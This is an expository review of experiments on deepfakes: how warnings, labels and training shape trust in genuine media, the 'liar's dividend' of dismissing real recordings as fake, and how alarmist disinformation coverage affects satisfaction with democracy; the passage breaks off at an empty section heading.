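In a 2020 experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people a deepfake and measured the doubt it left. Their 2,005 British participants each watched one of three versions of Jordan Peele's Obama video. Two short versions contained only the fake Obama, who insults Donald Trump. The full version also revealed Peele's impersonation and warned about deepfakes. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever insulted Trump in those words.

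About one in six participants believed that he had, whichever cut they saw. Leaving out the reveal mainly increased uncertainty. Of those who saw the short cuts, 35.1% and 36.9% answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full version. Uncertain participants also reported less trust in news on social media, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, controlling for how much they had trusted it beforehand.

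The experiment provides little evidence that deepfakes lower trust in news by making people uncertain. The short cuts raised the share of uncertain participants by about 8.5 percentage points, which corresponds to an effect on trust of −0.015 points (0.085 × −0.175). The remaining effect on trust was +0.005 points, so on average the participants who saw the short cuts trusted social media news a negligible 0.01 points less than those who saw the reveal. The experiment also didn't assign uncertainty at random, so whatever made some people uncertain could also have made them less trusting. And because everybody saw the deepfake, the experiment can't show what trust would have been without one.

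The result for uncertainty is more solid, and it runs against the warning experiments, because here the people who received a warning were less uncertain than the others. The reveal explained that one particular clip was fake and how Peele had made it, which resolved their doubt about it. A general warning raises doubt about every clip without identifying which ones are fake.

### Doubt about images and use of a newspaper

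Campante and colleagues gave readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung a quiz that let them discover how badly they recognized AI images, without warning or deceiving them. Readers got 28% of the questions right, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers.

The quiz described earlier slightly lowered trust in every outlet, but readers visited the Süddeutsche more often afterwards and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the Süddeutsche and in Germany's public broadcasters fell by 0.02 points, and trust in Instagram and the tabloid Bild fell by 0.05 points.

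Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and every source has some error. AI fakes increase the error of every source, but a careful newspaper filters out some of the added error. Suppose a newspaper's error is 1 and a social media feed's is 2, and AI adds 0.5 to the newspaper's error and 1 to the feed's. Readers then have reason to trust the newspaper less, because it is less accurate than before, but also to use it more, because its lead over the feed has grown from 1 to 1.5.

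The trust figures fit the model only partly. The Süddeutsche's lead over Instagram and Bild grew a little, but trust in TikTok fell by no more than trust in the newspaper. The extra visits are easier to explain because they came from heavy readers, who were already making more than 11 visits a day, while light readers did not change their habits. The quiz seems to have sent people back to a source they already relied on, which is somewhat encouraging, but mainly for newspapers that already have loyal readers.

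Readers who found the quiz hard became much more concerned about misinformation than those who found it easy, and they accounted for most of the extra visits. This is consistent with failure having changed their minds, but people who find such a quiz hard may also differ in other ways.

The experiment did not test belief in authentic media directly, because it did not show readers a real photograph afterwards and ask if they believed it. From September 12 to October 1, 2025, members of the same team ran a larger experiment, sending material about deepfakes to part of a mailing list of about 100,000 subscribers. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), this experiment was again about reading and subscriptions.

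### Training that improves discernment

Damage to discernment is avoidable. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short trainings for spotting deepfake images. The final analysis included 1,112 Americans, who judged 15 images, ten of them fake. The last column of the table compares each group's discernment, as defined above, with that of the untrained group.

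| Training | Fakes recognized | Real images recognized | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 83.0% | +6.5 points |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | +9.0 points |
| A game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 81.4% | +1.8 points |
| Ten rounds of practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | −1.0 points |
| An explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% | +3.2 points |

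Only the two sets of tips led to a statistically significant increase in the recognition of fakes. They covered signs such as merged fingers, overly glossy skin, impossible shadows and reflections that don't match.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that the trainings did not make people more skeptical of real images, but their tests can't support this. They had decided in advance that a change of less than five points would be small enough to ignore, but they could not rule out a larger one for any of the five trainings. For the tips with example images, the results are compatible with anything from a one-point gain in recognizing real images to a nine-point loss. With fewer than 200 people in the group, the study may have missed a harmful effect.

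If the four-point loss is real, training with example images would increase the total number of correct judgments only where more than about 23% of images are fake. For the written tips, the threshold would be about 12%. In the experiment, two-thirds of the images were fake. Among 1,000 images with 10 fakes, people trained with example images would catch 1.3 more fakes but wrongly reject 39 more real photographs. So even training that improves discernment can make people wrong more often in a newsfeed where fakes are rare.

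A researcher writing in the Conway Daily Sun reports that training people with either text-based information or an interactive game made them better at spotting fake video and audio of politicians. Whether their discernment improved also depends on how the training affected their belief in real recordings. According to Geissler and colleagues, some earlier tips for spotting AI images helped people detect fakes but made them worse at recognizing real images.

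Another drawback of tips about visual flaws is that real recordings have flaws too. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) took a genuine educational video about viruses and laid a faint, slightly mistimed copy of the picture over it. American viewers found the message less credible than viewers of the clean version did, although they had received no warning. Dark or shaky phone recordings may lose credibility in the same way, and viewers who have just learned to look for glitches might judge them even more harshly. The tips will also become outdated as image generators stop making mistakes such as merged fingers.

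### Labels on AI content

A label warns about a single item, so in principle it should not affect belief in anything else. But most AI labels indicate how an item was made, not whether it is true. An accurate news report can have an AI-made illustration, and readers may take the label as a reason to doubt the report.

There is evidence that they do. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), researchers showed an article to a representative sample of British adults and labeled it as AI-generated for half of them. Readers who saw the label thought the article less accurate, though the label had little effect beyond that. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment on labeled images in which the labels had three effects:

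- People believed false claims less when a labeled AI image accompanied them.
- They also became more skeptical of true claims with labeled AI images.
- They became more willing to believe false claims with human-made images.

Participants apparently took "made by AI" to mean "false" and "made by a person" to mean "true". A label warning that an item may mislead avoids this confusion, but then somebody has to decide which items are misleading.

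Putting warnings on some items also makes people find unlabeled items more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on this "implied truth effect", which persists even when researchers explain how the labeling works.

Labeling some fakes can make readers more likely to believe unlabeled posts, which may benefit authentic media, although it is usually considered a danger. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, 100 of them fake, and the platform labels 60 of the fakes and none of the real posts. Only 40 of the remaining 940 posts are fake, or 4.3% instead of 10%, so readers are right to trust them somewhat more. If belief in unlabeled posts rises by five points, readers believe 45 more real posts and two more fakes. A general warning has the reverse effect, mostly reducing belief in real posts, because most posts are real. Labeling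 does more harm than good if the platform misses most fakes or labels many real posts by mistake.

The same review describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles that were all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they believed the profiles were a mix of human and AI writing. People may therefore become wary because they think fakes are hidden among real items, and both general warnings and partial labeling encourage that thought.

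Many readers may pay labels little attention. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. They also varied whether the photograph had a credit and whether the AI image had a label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed on average, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

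### Why the results differ

A message's effect depends a good deal on its content. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt but no way to tell what to doubt, so they doubt real media as well as fake. Tips give them something to check, and a reveal like Peele's identifies the fake. Lewis and colleagues cite research on false headlines in which specific warnings reduced belief in true headlines less than general warnings did. Their own experiment suggests that a warning has to be about a specific item, because most people who knew that one of five clips was fake still misidentified a real one as the fake.

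None of these experiments tested a balanced account, such as a warning with information on how rare political deepfakes have been. Ternovski and colleagues caution that their findings concern alarmist messages and may not apply to other ways of informing people.

Practice with feedback has done little so far, though it is often recommended. In Geissler and colleagues' study, people who were told after each of ten images whether they had been right ended up no better than people without training. An earlier study that Ternovski and colleagues cite also found no improvement over ten attempts. Feedback that an answer was wrong doesn't identify what the person should have noticed. Hundreds of attempts might work better, but few newspaper readers would complete that many.

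The measured effect of a warning can depend heavily on the question asked. After the same Romney clip and warning, the share of participants who called the video a deepfake rose by about 10 percentage points, and the share who agreed that he had ever supported access to abortion fell by 14. But when participants wrote down three facts about Romney in their own words, the share who described him as supporting abortion rights fell by only 3 points. Trust in an outlet is an even less direct measure of belief in a particular recording, and the Süddeutsche experiment shows that people's behavior can move in the opposite direction from the trust they report.

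Asking people whether something is real can also distort the result. Tulin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people spontaneously question what they hear less than 10% of the time. Asking everyone in a survey to look for fakes makes even the unwarned group suspicious, as happened when a third of Lewis and colleagues' participants found something odd in five real clips. Experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people doubt real recordings in daily life, and could also understate the effect of a warning on someone who would otherwise never have questioned a recording.

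Most of these experiments measured belief within minutes of the message, and most effects that researchers tracked for longer shrank. Two weeks after training, the group that had seen example images recognized 68.4% of fakes and the untrained group 63.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups differed by no more than two percentage points in recognizing real images. The later Süddeutsche follow-up found no extra concern about misinformation and was precise enough to rule out a lasting rise as large as the original one. However, the quiz group's advantage in keeping subscriptions grew from 0.4 percentage points after two months to 1.2 after five, long after the extra visits had faded, and it isn't clear why.

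If someone reads one alarming article about deepfakes a year, the added doubt about real videos may well fade before it matters, but seeing such warnings every day might keep that doubt from ever fading.

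## When real recordings are dismissed as fake

A politician caught on a genuine recording can exploit doubts about deepfakes by claiming that the recording is one. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019, California Law Review) calls the benefit of such a lie the liar's dividend. Later experiments found that politicians clearly benefit from denying written reports, but the benefit of denying video is less certain. None tested the most worrying part of the original argument, that news coverage of deepfakes makes a denial work better.

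### How the lie is supposed to work

The argument has four steps:

1. The public learns that convincing fakes exist.
2. A genuine recording shows someone saying or doing something damaging.
3. That person calls the recording a deepfake.
4. Some listeners believe the denial, or at least become unsure.

Chesney and Citron concluded that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers". Their argument requires awareness, not fear, since someone can find deepfakes funny and still know that a video could be one. Whether listeners accept a denial also depends on the speaker's reputation and on what the listeners want to believe. Chesney and Citron expected some people to use deepfakes as an excuse for rejecting unwelcome evidence. If that is the main reason denials work, people with no side to defend should be harder to convince that a real recording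 is fake.

A simple calculation shows how awareness and reputation combine. Suppose an innocent politician always denies a fake recording, and a guilty one denies a real recording with probability q. After hearing a denial, a listener should conclude:

odds that the recording is fake = odds before the denial / q.

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the clip is fake, and that half of guilty politicians would falsely deny a real clip (q = 0.5). The denial raises her suspicion to about 10%. If heavy coverage had already raised her suspicion to 20%, the same denial would raise it to 33%. The coverage therefore increases the denial's effect from about 5 percentage points to 13, as Chesney and Citron would predict.

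But if she thinks a guilty politician would almost certainly deny it too, q is close to 1 and the denial is almost no evidence of innocence. Falsely calling a real recording fake should therefore work best for people with a reputation for honesty, and less well as more liars do it.

### Denying text and denying video

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. About 3,500 watched a clip of the remark and the rest read about it.

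In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One kind of denial played on general uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed political opponents to rally supporters. The table shows how much each kind raised support for the politician, compared with silence, in the two experiments that used both text and video.

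| Denial | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | 0.19 SD | 0.24 SD | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Blaming opponents | 0.15 SD | 0.21 SD | No clear effect | 0.14 SD |

For text, a single denial had a substantial effect. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of participants declined to support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician issued a denial.

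Across the experiments with text, blaming opponents raised support for the politician in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing party. The difference between the parties was not reliable among the participants who paid the most attention.

The clearest results are for written reports, though, which anyone could fake long before AI. For video, where deepfakes matter most, three of the four tests found no benefit from dismissing real footage as fake.

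The exception came in November 2022, when blaming opponents worked against video. Greater awareness of deepfakes might explain this, since only 8% of participants had not heard of them, down from 22% in February 2021, but it should also have strengthened the appeal to uncertainty, which still had no clear effect. The 2022 experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was probably stronger, and recruited people through a different survey platform. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these differences mattered.

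The comparison between text and video is also flawed because politicians in the text groups only denied that a story was true, while those in the video groups claimed that someone had made a deepfake of them. The second claim may be harder to believe regardless of how much people trust video.

It is unclear how much of the dividend comes from people disbelieving the scandal. In the last experiment, which used only text, 44% of participants believed the politician had really made the remark when the politician stayed silent, compared with 36% and 35% after the two denials. Earlier experiments, which asked about belief less precisely, found no clear drop. Some of the dividend may instead come from people liking politicians who fight back.

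### Whether better fakes have changed the result for video

Fakes have become much better since November 2022, so a false claim that a video is a deepfake should be more plausible now. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between denial and silence for video since then. The closest study is *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), a University of Würzburg experiment carried out in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students.

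Participants watched real footage in which an American state politician, either the Republican Dade Phelan or the Democrat Robin Comey, slurred their speech. The researchers asked them to imagine finding the video on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. The participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After deepfake claim | After apology |
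|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Suspicion that Phelan's video was manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Suspicion that Comey's video was manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The effect on leadership ratings was 1.22 points, or roughly one standard deviation, far larger than any effect in the American experiments. But an apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, which would damage almost anyone's standing as a leader. The study had no group in which the politician said nothing, so it is unclear whether the lie raised the ratings or the apology lowered them. The result therefore doesn't contradict the American finding that denying a video usually works no better than silence.

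The apology causes the same problem for the video ratings, because it confirms that the footage is real. Even so, after the deepfake claim, the average viewer of Phelan's genuine video leaned towards thinking it was manipulated. Comey's viewers rated his video close to 4, or "undecided". Party loyalty can't explain much of this, since the politicians were unfamiliar foreigners. But participants read a definition of deepfakes just before rating the video, which may have made them more suspicious than they would have been at home.

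### When someone else makes the accusation

Someone other than the person in the recording can also make the accusation. In an experiment in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023), 788 Dutch people watched a real but little-known video of European commissioner Frans Timmermans promoting the Green Deal, the European Union's climate plan. Some then read a bogus fact-check claiming either that the video contained inaccurate statements or that it was a deepfake by "the climate lobby". Others read one three days later, and a control group never saw one.

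Both accusations made the video less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much. People can evidently lose confidence in a recording because of an accusation they don't quite believe. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's credibility was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation.

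Support for the Green Deal did not change. In the first round, credibility fell most among people who considered climate change urgent, perhaps because they had believed the video in the first place. The accusation did not work best on people with a motive to accept it.

A chance difference between groups weakens the evidence. Two groups that had both seen only the video in the first round differed significantly in how credible they found it. The effect of the deepfake accusation was significant in comparisons with only two of the three groups that had not yet seen an accusation.

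Politicians seem to risk little by accusing news outlets of disinformation. *Populist attitudes and politicians’ disinformation accusations* (2022) reports an experiment with 1,330 people in which such accusations reduced trust in the accused outlet but hardly affected trust in the politician. Only people with strong populist attitudes also lost trust in the media in general. Schiff and colleagues likewise found that general trust in the media was about the same whether a politician issued a false denial or stayed silent.

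### Denials in real politics

A viral video appeared to show objects being tossed from an upstairs window of the White House. On September 2, 2025, President Trump said it had "got to be fake" because the windows were heavy and sealed, the Associated Press reported. But a White House official had already implied that the footage was real, saying it showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance", according to TIME's *Trump Says Viral Video Was 'Probably A.I.'*.

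Smith (2025), in *Trump says the video of garbage bags…*, reports Trump's remark that people blame AI to cover up bad things. The video showed nothing very damaging, and the news reports don't measure how many people believed him. The case is evidence that politicians use this excuse, but not that it works.

In June 2023, someone leaked a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and others discussing the country's 2018 revolution and its political leaders. Ardol said on X that the recording was AI-generated, but later investigations found it authentic. Mohamed analysed 105 popular replies to Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% expressed trust.

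The most common reason, at 35.2% of those given, was that AI could not have made the recording. One commenter pointed to moments when two voices overlapped. Others cited Ardol's reputation, and a few said he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. Distrust of Ardol fits the calculation above, because people who expect a politician to lie learn nothing from his denial. The argument about overlapping voices would be much weaker today because AI can now produce conversations like that. People who reply to a politician on X are not typical of the public, so public disbelief may have been lower.

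Another false claim from the same war was much more successful. Supporters of Sudan's army spread a story that Hemedti, who leads the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that videos of him were AI-generated. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organization Beam Reports in which 378 people had seen a video of him after the rumour began. Of these, 47.4% distrusted the video or were unsure about it.

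*Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* extends the liar's dividend to denials by an accused person's supporters, but here the denial came from Hemedti's enemies. Many people wanted the news of his death to be true, and a third of those surveyed said it had made them happy. Deepfakes were rare in Sudan, so experience of their misuse is unlikely to have caused the doubt. The story may not have depended on AI, because other versions said the man people saw was a twin or a humanoid robot.

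Such claims can be dangerous even when they don't protect anyone from a scandal. In Gabon, the allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues.

### Does more coverage make a denial work better?

Let S(c, d) be average support for a politician when coverage of deepfakes is at level c, with d = 1 if the politician denies the recording and d = 0 if the politician stays silent. The dividend is

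D(c) = S(c, 1) − S(c, 0).

Chesney and Citron claim that the liar's dividend, the benefit people gain by dismissing real recordings as fake, is larger when coverage of deepfakes is heavier. Testing this would require randomly varying both the coverage and the denial, which none of the studies described here did. Schiff and colleagues varied the denial, Grohmann and colleagues the politician's response, and Hameleers and Marquart the accusation. Ternovski and colleagues varied a warning about deepfakes, but nobody in their videos denied anything.

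The American experiments are at most weak evidence that the dividend grows with awareness of deepfakes. The dividend for text was 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations larger in November 2022 than in February 2021, and awareness had grown over that period. But chance could easily produce differences of that size, and much else had changed.

Coverage could also help a guilty politician without making the denial any more effective. In the earlier calculation, coverage raised the listener's suspicion from 5% to 20% before the politician denied anything. If the listener were already 80% sure that the clip was fake, a denial would add only about nine points, less than it added at 20%. In a very suspicious public, D could therefore shrink even as liars became safer. Coverage might also encourage more politicians to lie, which would do harm even if each lie worked no better than before.

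A proper experiment would have four groups, with and without coverage and with and without a denial. It would need to be large. Suppose a denial normally raises support by 0.2 standard deviations and coverage increases this to 0.3. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference of 0.1, the number of participants would have to be about

N = 16 × 2.8² / 0.1² ≈ 12,500.

In the sample-size calculation, the 16 comes from comparing four equal groups, and 2.8 is the usual multiplier for 80% power at a 5% significance level. The required sample is nearly as large as those of all five American experiments combined. Participants should also see the coverage some days before the recording, rather than directly above it.

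### The old-fashioned denial

Politicians were denying genuine evidence before most people had heard of deepfakes. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". The same year, an American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his own insulting remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes". Schiff and colleagues cite both as cases where experts had confirmed that the evidence was genuine.

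Their third experiment tested whether politicians gain more support by calling a real scandal misinformation than by simply denying it. In October 2021, 2,996 people read about a scandal and then saw the politician apologize, simply deny it, or claim that it was misinformation. The misinformation claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the apology. It also raised support by 0.06 standard deviations compared with the simple denial, but that difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from no advantage over denial to an advantage of about 0.14.

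This is a good reason not to attribute the whole liar's dividend to AI. AI may still contribute to it, because simple denials may also work better than they once did if people have become more distrustful. The experiment also used only text. Grohmann and colleagues argue that before deepfakes, someone faced with clear video of a misdeed could hardly deny that it had happened. If AI has given liars anything new, it is a way to deny video, for which there is the least evidence.

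### What provenance records can restore

Provenance records, which document where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it, already help expose fakes. In October 2026, a video of an officer freeing a bear cub from a highway barrier spread online. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Verify tool found a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that identified the video as made with OpenAI's tools.

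A false denial creates the opposite problem, because someone then has to show that a recording is real. A missing watermark is often weak evidence of that. Suppose a disputed clip is equally likely to be real or fake. If 80% of fakes like it carry a watermark that the detection tool can read, not finding one lowers the chance that the clip is fake from 50% to 17%. If only 20% do, the chance falls to 44%. A politician can always claim that the forger used a tool that doesn't add watermarks.

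Disclosure laws also don't establish that an unlabelled video is real. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* quotes the EU's AI Act, which requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to say so. An unlabelled video could still be a fake made by someone who ignored the law.

A camera that cryptographically signs each file as it records can provide much better evidence, because anyone can then check that the file has not changed. But Chesney and Citron warned that authentication systems would be of limited use until one became widespread enough for the main platforms to require it. Damaging recordings are also often leaked, and a source who wants to stay anonymous may remove the signature. If signed files became normal, politicians could cite a missing signature as a reason to reject genuine phone footage.

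People also have to believe the record, and they may not trust whoever checks it. Mohamed considers technical solutions unrealistic for Sudan in the short term and recommends fact-checking and media literacy instead, though many Sudanese accuse fact-checkers of bias. In one of the American experiments, a fact-check eliminated the benefit of a false denial, but that benefit had been only 0.08 standard deviations.

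Even perfect proof that a video is real would address only one reason why denials work. In the Würzburg experiment, Grohmann and colleagues estimated that suspicion of the video accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22 points by which the deepfake claim outperformed an apology. The estimate is rough, because participants who thought better of the politician may have been more willing to call the video fake. If it is close to right, proving the video real would have removed only about a sixth of the denial's advantage.

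## How alarm affects confidence in elections and institutions

In a 2022 experiment, a single alarming article about disinformation made Americans slightly less satisfied with their democracy. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether alarm has this effect and whether a calmer message avoids it. Few studies have tested news about AI specifically. Some evidence suggests that such news makes certain voters think elections are less fair, but nobody seems to have shown that it makes them doubt the vote count.

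### Four attitudes that are easy to confuse

Someone can trust the vote count and still think democracy works badly, perhaps because rich donors have too much influence. Studies often treat such attitudes as a single "trust in democracy", but at least four are worth separating:

- belief that officials count votes correctly
- satisfaction with how democracy works in practice
- support for democracy as a system of government
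- trust in particular institutions, such as the federal government.

These attitudes can differ widely within the same country. *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions* (Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of Australians taken just after the federal election of May 2025. In it, 77.9% said officials had counted votes fairly "often" or "very often", and 73.3% were satisfied with the way democracy works, but only 43.1% had much confidence in the federal government.

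Confidence in the count also depends on whose votes are being counted. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), one group of about 830 American voters rated their confidence in the count from 0 to 10. Their ratings averaged about 7.8 for their own ballot and 6.6 for ballots across the country. People may trust a polling station they know more than distant ones they only read about, so alarming news could lower confidence in the national count without affecting confidence in the local one.

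### An alarmist article and a balanced one

The best-known experiment on alarm and democracy concerns disinformation in general, not AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran it on May 9, 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and reported it in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024). They randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarmist article, a balanced article or, as a control, nothing, with about 600 people in each group.

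Both texts looked like ordinary journalism and contained only true information. The alarmist article described studies that people often cite to show the dangers of disinformation, along with warnings and reactions from governments. The balanced article described the same studies in almost the same words, then added research showing that false news reaches few people and has limited effects. Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds.

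The table shows how each article changed average answers, compared with the control group. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat of disinformation | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Support for restricting speech online | +0.19 | +0.02 |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 | +0.04 |
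| Acceptance of election results | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Support for open political debate | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The alarmist article had statistically significant effects of about 0.11 standard deviations on each of the first three outcomes. The balanced article's only significant effect was to lower perceived threat by about half a standard deviation.

Neither article changed support for democracy itself, which was much higher than satisfaction to begin with, averaging 4.9 out of 7 compared with 3.0. People can evidently become less satisfied with how their democracy is doing without wanting to replace it. Acceptance of election results did not clearly change either, though the question was unusual. Participants had to say whether people should accept a result even if the winning side had repeatedly used arguments based on false information.

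The questions about speech also made the tradeoff explicit. One, for example, was whether the government should restrict false information online even if this limited people's freedom to publish or read. The alarmist article therefore made people slightly more willing to give up some freedom of speech, not just more opposed to false information.

The evidence on satisfaction is fairly weak. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.37 points to −0.01, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say future research should check whether the finding holds up. The experiment also measured several outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch registered their predictions in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a lucky result.

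A bigger problem is that readers may not have found the balanced article balanced. In a pretest, 150 people rated how big a problem made-up news was according to each article. The alarmist article scored 6.7 out of 7 and the balanced one 2.2. A balanced account states both a danger and its limits, but readers took this one to mean that the danger was small, so the experiment may have compared alarm with something close to reassurance.

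Another odd result is that the balanced article lowered perceived threat by 0.81 points but did not raise satisfaction. The alarmist article raised perceived threat by 0.17 points and lowered satisfaction by 0.19. If the change in perceived threat were the whole cause, the balanced article should have raised satisfaction by about 0.9 points, but the data rule out a rise of more than about 0.2. Either fear affects satisfaction more when it rises than when it falls, or the articles affected satisfaction through something other than fear.

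### When reassurance also lowers satisfaction

A later study, also about online misinformation in general, suggests that merely bringing up the subject may do harm. Erik Nisbet, Chloe Mortenson and R. Kelly Garrett published the study, which combines a panel with an experiment, in *Social Media + Society* in 2026. Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* introduces the work.

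A panel study surveyed Americans eight times between September 2020 and January 2021, and 672 people answered every time. When participants thought misinformation was more widespread than they usually did, their satisfaction with democracy was 0.10 points lower for each point on the scale. When they thought it was more persuasive to other people, their satisfaction was 0.13 points lower.

The link with persuasiveness was −0.25 for liberals and −0.09 for moderates, and there was no reliable link for conservatives. The researchers acknowledge that people may have become unhappy with democracy first and then blamed misinformation. The disputed presidential election could also have changed both attitudes.

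In the October 2022 experiment, participants saw one of four infographics about election misinformation online, except for a control group, which saw none. The table gives each group's difference in satisfaction from the control group.

| What the infographic said about misinformation | Difference in points | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread and persuasive | −0.26 | −0.14 |
| Widespread but not persuasive | −0.26 | −0.14 |
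| Rare but persuasive | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| Rare and not persuasive | −0.38 | −0.21 |

The researchers had expected the last message, which was clearly reassuring, to raise satisfaction. Instead, satisfaction dropped most with that message, although the differences between the four messages could be due to chance. Only the result for "rare but persuasive" was too small to distinguish from no effect.

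Nisbet, Mortenson and Garrett offer three explanations. People who learn that misinformation isn't to blame for their country's troubles may conclude that something worse is causing them. Participants also rated the reassuring infographic as less credible than the others, so they may have disbelieved it and reacted against it. Or people may have learned from years of bad news to think worse of democracy whenever the subject comes up.

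However, how the researchers excluded participants could have produced the same pattern. They assigned about 650 people to each group and removed those who failed an attention check. People who saw an infographic also had to pass a comprehension check, which the control group did not take. Judging from the published statistics, about 540 people remained in the control group but only about 410 in each of the others. If people who understand such infographics tend to be less satisfied with democracy, removing the rest would lower average satisfaction in all four infographic groups even if the infographics had no effect. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and race, but that may not have fully corrected for this difference.

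There is a hint of the same pattern in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's data, where no such exclusions took place. In their control group, each extra point of perceived threat went with about 0.21 points less satisfaction. Suppose that this link is causal and that reading anything at all about disinformation lowers satisfaction by a further 0.16 points. The predicted effects are then:

- alarmist article: −0.16 − (0.17 × 0.21) = −0.20
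- balanced article: −0.16 + (0.81 × 0.21) = +0.01.

The actual effects were −0.19 and 0.00. This explanation would account for why the balanced article calmed people without making them happier with democracy. The estimates are too imprecise to prove it, and the 0.16 was chosen to fit them. A direct test would add a group that reads an article of similar length on an unrelated subject, such as gardening.

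### Why the experiments disagree

In a third experiment, reported in *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues showed alarmist, balanced or reassuring messages about misinformation to people in Austria and the Czech Republic, with 2,300 participants in each country. According to their preliminary findings, no message significantly changed satisfaction with democracy.

The messages did have other effects. The alarmist message made people see a greater threat to democracy and left them more polarized than the other two did. The reassuring message reduced the perceived threat. People who read the balanced message were more willing to speak out against misinformation and trusted social networks less.

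The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the true effect on satisfaction is small and experiments of this size often miss it. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 / n) standard deviations.

A study with 600 people per group can reliably detect effects of 0.16 or larger. It would detect a true effect of 0.11, the size found in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, only about half the time. If Eberl and colleagues divided each country's participants equally among three messages and a control group, their chance of detecting that effect was slightly lower in either country alone. Combining the countries would have raised it to about three in four. One positive result and one null result are therefore not very surprising. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend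 to overestimate it, because a small effect reaches significance only when the estimate is larger than the true value.

The two studies also used the word "balanced" differently. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch balanced warnings about the danger with evidence that disinformation has limited reach, while Eberl and colleagues balanced them with messages about what individuals can do. Telling people that they can help might encourage them to act without making the danger seem smaller, so the two results for balanced messages can't directly confirm or contradict each other.

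Existing worry probably matters too, but it doesn't neatly explain the results. In the American control group, the average perceived threat was already 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for the alarmist article to raise it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore predicted stronger effects in countries with less alarm. But there was no clear effect on satisfaction in Austria or the Czech Republic, which does not support that prediction unless people there were just as worried to begin with.

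Political differences between the samples may matter more. American politics is unusually polarized, and accusations of spreading disinformation are part of that polarization. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants were also younger than the general population, with a median age of 35, and leaned left. In the 2020 panel, the link between misinformation and dissatisfaction was strongest among liberals, so a sample with more conservatives might have shown a smaller effect, although Nisbet, Mortenson and Garrett found no such difference when they checked for it in their 2022 experiment.

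### News about AI and the fairness of elections

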